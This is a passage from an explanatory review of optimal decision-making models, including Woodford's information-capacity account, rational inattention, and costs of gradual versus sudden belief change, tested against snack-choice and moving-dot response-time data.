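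A boundary that falls faster in rich environments can't easily explain an effect that depends on the pair a person is choosing between. Pirrone, Wen and Li (2018), in *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, compared that explanation with one in which the values directly affect how evidence accumulates within a trial. They found evidence for the direct effect, and Bhui reports that they found no support for the predictions of Tajima and colleagues.

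Steverson and colleagues show that deciding faster between good options is optimal if delay reduces a reward's value by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If each second of delay takes away 5%, a second spent choosing between two meals worth 10 loses 0.5, while a second spent choosing between two meals worth 1 loses 0.05. Because delay loses more when the meals are better, the person choosing between the better meals should stop sooner.

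Satisfaction that levels off would produce the same behaviour by lowering the benefit of thinking about two good options rather than raising the cost. Marshall, Reina and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* that the two explanations are therefore hard to separate. They extended the theory of percentage costs to three options, ran new experiments, and interpret the results as evidence for such costs.

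Percentage costs are a natural assumption for an animal that eats what it chooses straight away. As Fudenberg and colleagues point out, they fit most laboratory studies poorly, because each choice takes only a few seconds and participants receive their reward at the end of the session, so thinking for another second barely delays the snack. People might still choose as if the delay mattered, out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere, but their choices would then be optimal for those other situations and not for the experiment.

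The circuit could also produce the effect, whatever the cost of time. In the network of two mutually inhibiting accumulators described earlier, the boundary on the difference between them is lower when their total input is larger. Raising both inputs by 0.5 in the earlier example leaves the drift rate unchanged but lowers the boundary from about 0.83 to about 0.5, so such a network would choose faster between two better foods.

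## Evidence limited by information capacity

Almost every policy so far optimised only when to stop, with the quality of the evidence taken as given. Woodford instead fixed the stopping rule, as in the DDM, and let the brain choose what evidence to send to the accumulator, within a limit on how much information it can transmit. If the best evidence under this limit looked like the DDM's, the noise would be part of the optimal solution, because perfectly reliable evidence would use too much capacity.

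### A brain that designs its own signals

In Woodford's model, a sensor sends a series of signals about the options, each either R ("right is better") or L ("left is better"). A decoder tracks n, the number of R signals minus the number of L signals, and chooses right when n reaches N and left when it reaches −N. Woodford suggests reading each signal as a spike from a neuron that prefers one side or the other, which would make the decoder work like the accumulator of MT spikes described earlier.

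Choosing right yields V and choosing left yields −V. Let λ(n) be the probability that the next signal is R when the lead is n. In the DDM, λ depends on V but not on n. Woodford lets it be any function of both.

If nothing limited how reliable the signals could be, the best sensor would always send R when V is positive. The decoder would then choose correctly after exactly N signals, however small V was, so people would never make mistakes and close choices would take no longer than easy ones. The model therefore needs a limit on reliability, which Woodford measures by mutual information.

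Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about its cause. Entropy, −Σ p ln p summed over the possibilities, measures this uncertainty. It is zero when one possibility is certain and ln 2, or 0.69, when two are equally likely. Suppose the right and left options are equally likely to be better, and a signal is correct 73% of the time. The signal reduces entropy from 0.69 to 0.58, so it carries 0.11 nats of information. A signal that is correct 52.3% of the time carries only 0.001 nats.

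The brain can transmit only a certain number of nats per decision on average. This limit is equivalent to a price of θ per nat. If R and L are equally common overall, a signal costs θD(λ), where

D(λ) = λ ln(2λ) + (1 − λ) ln(2(1 − λ))

The cost is zero for a signal as random as a coin toss and 0.69θ for a certain one.

### The best signals when there is no hurry

Suppose first that the options remain available for as long as the decision takes. If W(n) is the expected payoff from a lead of n, after subtracting the cost of future signals, Bellman's equation is

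W(n) = max over λ of {λW(n + 1) + (1 − λ)W(n − 1) − θD(λ)}

with W(N) = V and W(−N) = −V. The best λ satisfies

ln(λ/(1 − λ)) = [W(n + 1) − W(n − 1)]/θ

The brain should therefore send more reliable signals when one step of the lead makes more difference to the payoff. Solving the equations for positive V gives

λ(n) = 1/2 + 1/(2(n + b)), where b = N/tanh(V/θ)

If V/θ = 0.5 and N = 10, b is 21.6. The probability of an R signal is 0.523 at the start, 0.516 when the lead is one short of the correct threshold and 0.540 when it is one short of the wrong one. The evidence is therefore most reliable when the decoder is close to the wrong threshold. A DDM with the same accuracy would keep λ at 0.525 throughout.

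The probability of choosing right is 1/(1 + exp(−2V/θ)), or 73% in this example. The DDM gives the same kind of formula, so choices alone cannot distinguish the models, but response times can. Since λ(n) equals half of (n + 1 + b)/(n + b), most of the terms cancel when we multiply the probabilities of the signals in a sequence. All sequences that end at the correct threshold are therefore more likely than with a fair coin by one common factor, and all those that end at the wrong threshold are less likely by another. Given the choice, the number of signals has the same distribution as for a fair coin, whatever V is. A fair coin needs N² tosses on average to produce a lead of N on either side, so easy and hard choices both take 100 signals on average.

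The table compares this with a DDM that has the same accuracy and the same N.

| V/θ | Correct choices | Mean signals, Woodford | Mean signals, DDM | Nats used, Woodford | Nats used, DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 100 | 93 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 88% | 100 | 76 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 98% | 100 | 49 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Woodford's signals use no more information than the final choice contains, so the first row shows the same 0.11 nats as a single signal that is correct 73% of the time. The DDM makes easy choices quickly but uses up to 59% more information. If information is limited but time is not, the DDM is not optimal.

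### Choices between snacks

People choose faster when one option is much better. To account for this, Woodford assumes that the opportunity to choose may end after each signal, in which case an option is selected at random and the average payoff is zero. This assumption also makes correct choices faster than errors. Near the correct threshold, delay puts a likely gain at risk, so the signals should move the lead toward the threshold. Near the wrong threshold, a random choice would be better than continuing to the threshold, because it is worth zero on average and the wrong option is worth −V.

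Woodford tested the model on data from 39 people who each made 100 choices between two snacks. Jang and colleagues later used the same data to study where people look. The new model and the DDM each had three parameters, with the same values for everyone. The table gives the two models' weighted squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

| What the model had to predict | DDM | Woodford's model |
|---|---|---|
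| How often people chose each option | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean response time, by difference in rating | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Mean response time, by whether people chose the higher-rated snack | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Total | 14.5 | 12.3 |

Woodford's model has the lower total error, but only because it predicts that incorrect choices are slower than correct ones. The DDM better predicts how response times vary with difficulty. Woodford acknowledges that the overall result depends on how much weight each row gets.

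The DDM in this comparison also lacked drift variability, which would have let it produce slow errors too. A person does not always perceive the same difference in value between snacks rated 7 and 5, and 39 people will not all be equally sensitive to such differences. An extended DDM fitted to each person might remove the new model's advantage.

The fitted parameters are odd as well. Each signal takes 0.25 milliseconds, and the opportunity survives each one with probability 0.9996, so it lasts about 0.6 seconds on average. According to the model, choosing between two equally good snacks takes 2.5 seconds on average, and only about one such choice in eight would finish before the opportunity vanished. In the experiment the snacks never vanished. Woodford answers that the brain's automatic processes are adapted to a typical environment, not to the experiment, but it would be strange for them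 to be adapted to an environment where most opportunities disappear before people can choose.

The other rival was rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims proposed in 2003. It limits mutual information but does not specify how the decision unfolds. The best single signal recommends an option, and it produces the same formula for choice probabilities. If the response time counts as part of the output, it should carry no information about the options beyond what the choice carries, because any extra information would use up capacity. Easy and hard choices should then take equally long, but they do not. Adding a penalty for delay does not help, because the best policy would then be to choose at once.

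### Is mutual information the right limit?

Shannon's theory gives mutual information a special role in communications engineering, but Hébert and Woodford (2017), in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, doubt that this role carries over to decisions. Shannon's theorems assume that a sender can encode many messages together before the receiver decodes any of them, but someone who has to make one decision now cannot combine it with many others.

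Mutual information also does not depend on how similar two situations look. In one experiment, people see 100 balls and say whether more are red or blue. The reward for a correct answer is the same whether 51 or 98 balls are red, so a limit on mutual information implies that people will be equally accurate in both cases. But they do much better with 98. Likewise, observers judging moving dots are more accurate when the motion is stronger, although a correct answer earns the same reward. Hébert and Woodford therefore propose "neighborhood-based" costs, which are higher for distinguishing similar situations.

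Another approach is to calculate what information costs when the brain cannot design its evidence and has to watch a noisy stream, as in Wald's problem. Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, did this for two possible answers and a constant price c per second. They proved that the expected cost depends only on the beliefs the observer ends up with, not on the stopping rule that led there. For an observer who starts at 50%, it is

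cσ²/(2μ²) × average of (2g − 1) ln(g/(1 − g))

where g is the final belief. With μ = σ = 1 and a final belief of 88% in one answer or the other, the average is 1.52 and the expected time is half of that, the familiar 0.76 seconds.

This cost treats certainty differently from mutual information. Becoming completely certain takes forever in Wald's problem, but it uses only 0.69 nats of mutual information. For the two costs to agree, the cost per second of watching would have to be proportional to g(1 − g). A second of watching would then cost 36% as much for an observer who was 90% sure as for one who was undecided, and 4% as much for one who was 99% sure. Morris and Strack think this may describe some kinds of mental effort but find it less natural when people have to collect information physically.

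### Small steps or sudden jumps

Woodford optimised the signals but kept the DDM's thresholds. Hébert and Woodford (2023), in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, optimise both and ask when belief should change gradually, as in the DDM, and when it should jump. Their decision maker incurs a constant penalty per second and can make belief change in any way Bayes' rule permits, but only at a limited speed.

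Whether gradual learning is optimal depends on how much capacity a large change in belief uses compared with many small ones. Suppose someone starts at 50% and wants to end at 90% or 10%, which reduces entropy by 0.37 nats. If capacity is 1 nat per second, this takes 0.37 seconds on average, whether in one jump or a thousand small steps, because reductions in entropy add up. Now suppose that reducing entropy by D uses D + D² of capacity. One jump then uses 0.50, but many tiny steps still use only about 0.37 because the squared terms become negligible, so gradual learning is better. Hébert and Woodford prove a general result: if a large change always uses at least as much capacity as reaching the same belief gradually, some diffusion is optimal.

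That diffusion is not always the DDM, which has constant drift and noise. With two possible answers and a limit based on entropy, evidence should become stronger as the decision maker becomes more certain, and at a belief g of 90% it should be about 2.8 times as strong as at 50%. The DDM follows if the limit is instead based on Morris and Strack's measure, (2g − 1) ln(g/(1 − g)), and large jumps are penalized. By this measure, the DDM with μ = σ = 1 uses 2 units of capacity per second.

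Gradual learning is not optimal if delay reduces the reward by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition* (Zhong, 2022) shows that the best signal is then rare and decisive. The decision maker looks for strong evidence for the answer that currently seems more likely and acts as soon as it arrives. While none arrives, the decision maker becomes less confident in that answer and looks for evidence that is even stronger but rarer.

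Zhong explains that all the learning strategies in this model are equally fast on average and differ only in how variable their timing is. When the payoff shrinks by a fixed percentage per second, variable timing is attractive because each extra second of delay takes away less than the one before. With a constant penalty per second, all the strategies are equally good.

For decisions that take seconds, the advantage is tiny. If each second removed about 5% of the reward, a decision that always took one second would keep 95.12% of it. Waiting for a single decisive signal that took one second on average would keep 95.24%. Hébert and Woodford therefore concentrate on the case of almost no discounting. They also show that if large jumps in belief use enough of the information capacity, the best jumps shrink as discounting disappears, until belief diffuses.

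Response times can show whether people's beliefs change gradually or in jumps. Hébert and Woodford examined data that Simon Kelly and colleagues had collected from 20 people who judged the direction of moving dots under time pressure. A coloured cue indicated the more likely direction and was right 75% of the time, and people answered correctly on 84% of trials. If beliefs jump and the limit is on mutual information, then on trials with a misleading cue, the fastest 47% of answers should all follow the cue, while only 16% of the slower ones should. If learning is gradual, the share of answers that follow the cue should fall smoothly as response times increase.

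The share fell smoothly in the pooled data. Mixing people who switch at different times could produce this pattern, but for 15 of the 20 people the share also kept falling after it should have become constant. This counts against jumps combined with a limit on mutual information. It does not rule out jumps under other limits, because the researchers pooled displays that may have looked different to participants and so had different switching times.

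Hébert and Woodford suggest a cleaner test that nobody seemed to have run. The experimenter could add a bonus to every trial with leftward motion, whatever the person answers. This should change the timing of decisions if people wait for decisive signals but not if they learn gradually.

### Rare spikes that mean a lot

It is useful to know which signals are worth having, even though people and animals cannot always choose them. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, compare two sources of labels for a question with two possible answers. Crowd labels are correct 75% of the time. Labels from an expert pool are blank 90% of the time and otherwise correct 99.9% of the time.

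| Error rate | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 labels | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 20 labels on average, stopping when sure | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |

A buyer who gets exactly 20 labels sometimes receives 20 blanks and has to guess, whereas one who can choose when to stop keeps buying. Li and Liu prove that when sampling is extensive, the better source is the one whose observations add more, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the true answer. The average gain is 0.55 for a crowd label and 0.69 for an expert label.

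By this measure, the two MT pools, firing at 40 and 30 spikes per second, provide 10 × 0.288, or about 2.9 units per second. Two neurons would provide about the same if each fired once every two seconds for its preferred direction and 300 times less often for the opposite one. Frequent weak spikes are therefore not inherently better than rare decisive ones for an observer who can choose when to stop. The DDM describes MT evidence well because MT neurons happen to fire frequent, weak spikes. An observer with the rarer spikes would still follow Wald's rule, but their belief would change in jumps.

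### How neural is the constraint?

The MT and LIP recordings that Woodford cites support the parts of the model shared with the DDM. Woodford's model adds that the reliability of the signals depends on the lead, which would require the accumulator to influence its own input. But Woodford also reports that MT neurons quickly settle at a steady rate that depends on motion strength, so the recordings do not support this new feature in the dots task. Choices between foods must rely on other neurons, and Woodford argues only by analogy that they follow similar principles.

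The choice of mutual information has no direct physiological support either. If the brain is limited to a fixed set of noisy neurons, and more evidence simply takes more time, the cost of information is the one Morris and Strack derived. Li and Liu find the same form for two possible answers when someone produces information in bulk by sampling one source, and they credit Bloedel and Zhong (2025), among others, with characterising it. With this cost, two possible answers and a known strength of evidence, the flat-boundary DDM is again optimal, but this only restates Wald's result.

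A capacity limit may affect how the brain represents values. According to efficient coding, neurons that can distinguish only a limited number of levels should devote most of them to the most common values. Suppose the noise is constant and snack values follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The representation that transmits the most information stretches the scale where values are common, so a difference between two snacks near 9 has to be about seven times as large as one near 5 to be equally noticeable.

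In 2019 Rafael Polanía, Michael Woodford and Christian Ruff proposed that people store subjective values in this way and then decode them using what they know about how common each value is. Their model accounted for variability in both people's ratings of foods and their choices between them.

The drift rate in the DDM may therefore not be proportional to the difference in ratings. Efficient coding also predicts that if excellent snacks are rare, their values are harder to tell apart, so a person with an unchanged boundary should choose more slowly between two of them. The evidence that Steverson and colleagues cite suggests the opposite, so efficient coding cannot fully explain how total value affects response times.

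### Two stimuli at once

Limits on attention also matter when a decision depends on two stimuli. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends the DDM to these decisions with one accumulator for each stimulus. In one task, a person sees the letter A or B and then, after a delay, X or Y. One response is correct for A then X and for B then Y, and the other is correct for A then Y and for B then X.

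Suppose all four pairs are equally common. Someone who is 95% sure of the first letter but knows nothing about the second is only 50% sure of the response. If they are 95% sure of both letters, they are 91% sure of the response, because the response is also right when they are wrong about both letters. Evidence about the second letter is therefore worth more to someone who is surer of the first.

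Shvartsman and colleagues computed the policy that minimises a weighted sum of sampling costs and errors. Under this policy, a person watches both stimuli until one is clear enough and then attends only to the other. The evidence needed about one stimulus rises as the person becomes surer of the other. A fixed threshold on belief in the response does not reproduce this policy. The model reduces to the ordinary DDM if one stimulus is already known or has no bearing on the response.

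The same approach gives a reason for attention to narrow. In the flanker task, people report the direction of a central arrow and ignore the arrows on either side. Those arrows often mislead people who answer quickly. If the stimuli interfere with each other and the person can choose what to sample, the best policy is to sample everything at first and only the centre later. This result depends on the assumed penalties, which were 1 for sampling either stimulus alone, 1.5 for sampling both and 40 for an error, but the pattern held across a wide range of parameters.

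Shvartsman and colleagues also show that a network of four mutually inhibiting groups of neurons, one for each pair of stimuli, can reduce to two accumulators, much as the two-unit network reduces to the DDM. They derived this result mathematically and did not test it against recordings. Their most distinctive prediction is that making one letter harder to see in the letter task should sometimes speed up the response, because evidence about the other letter is then worth less.
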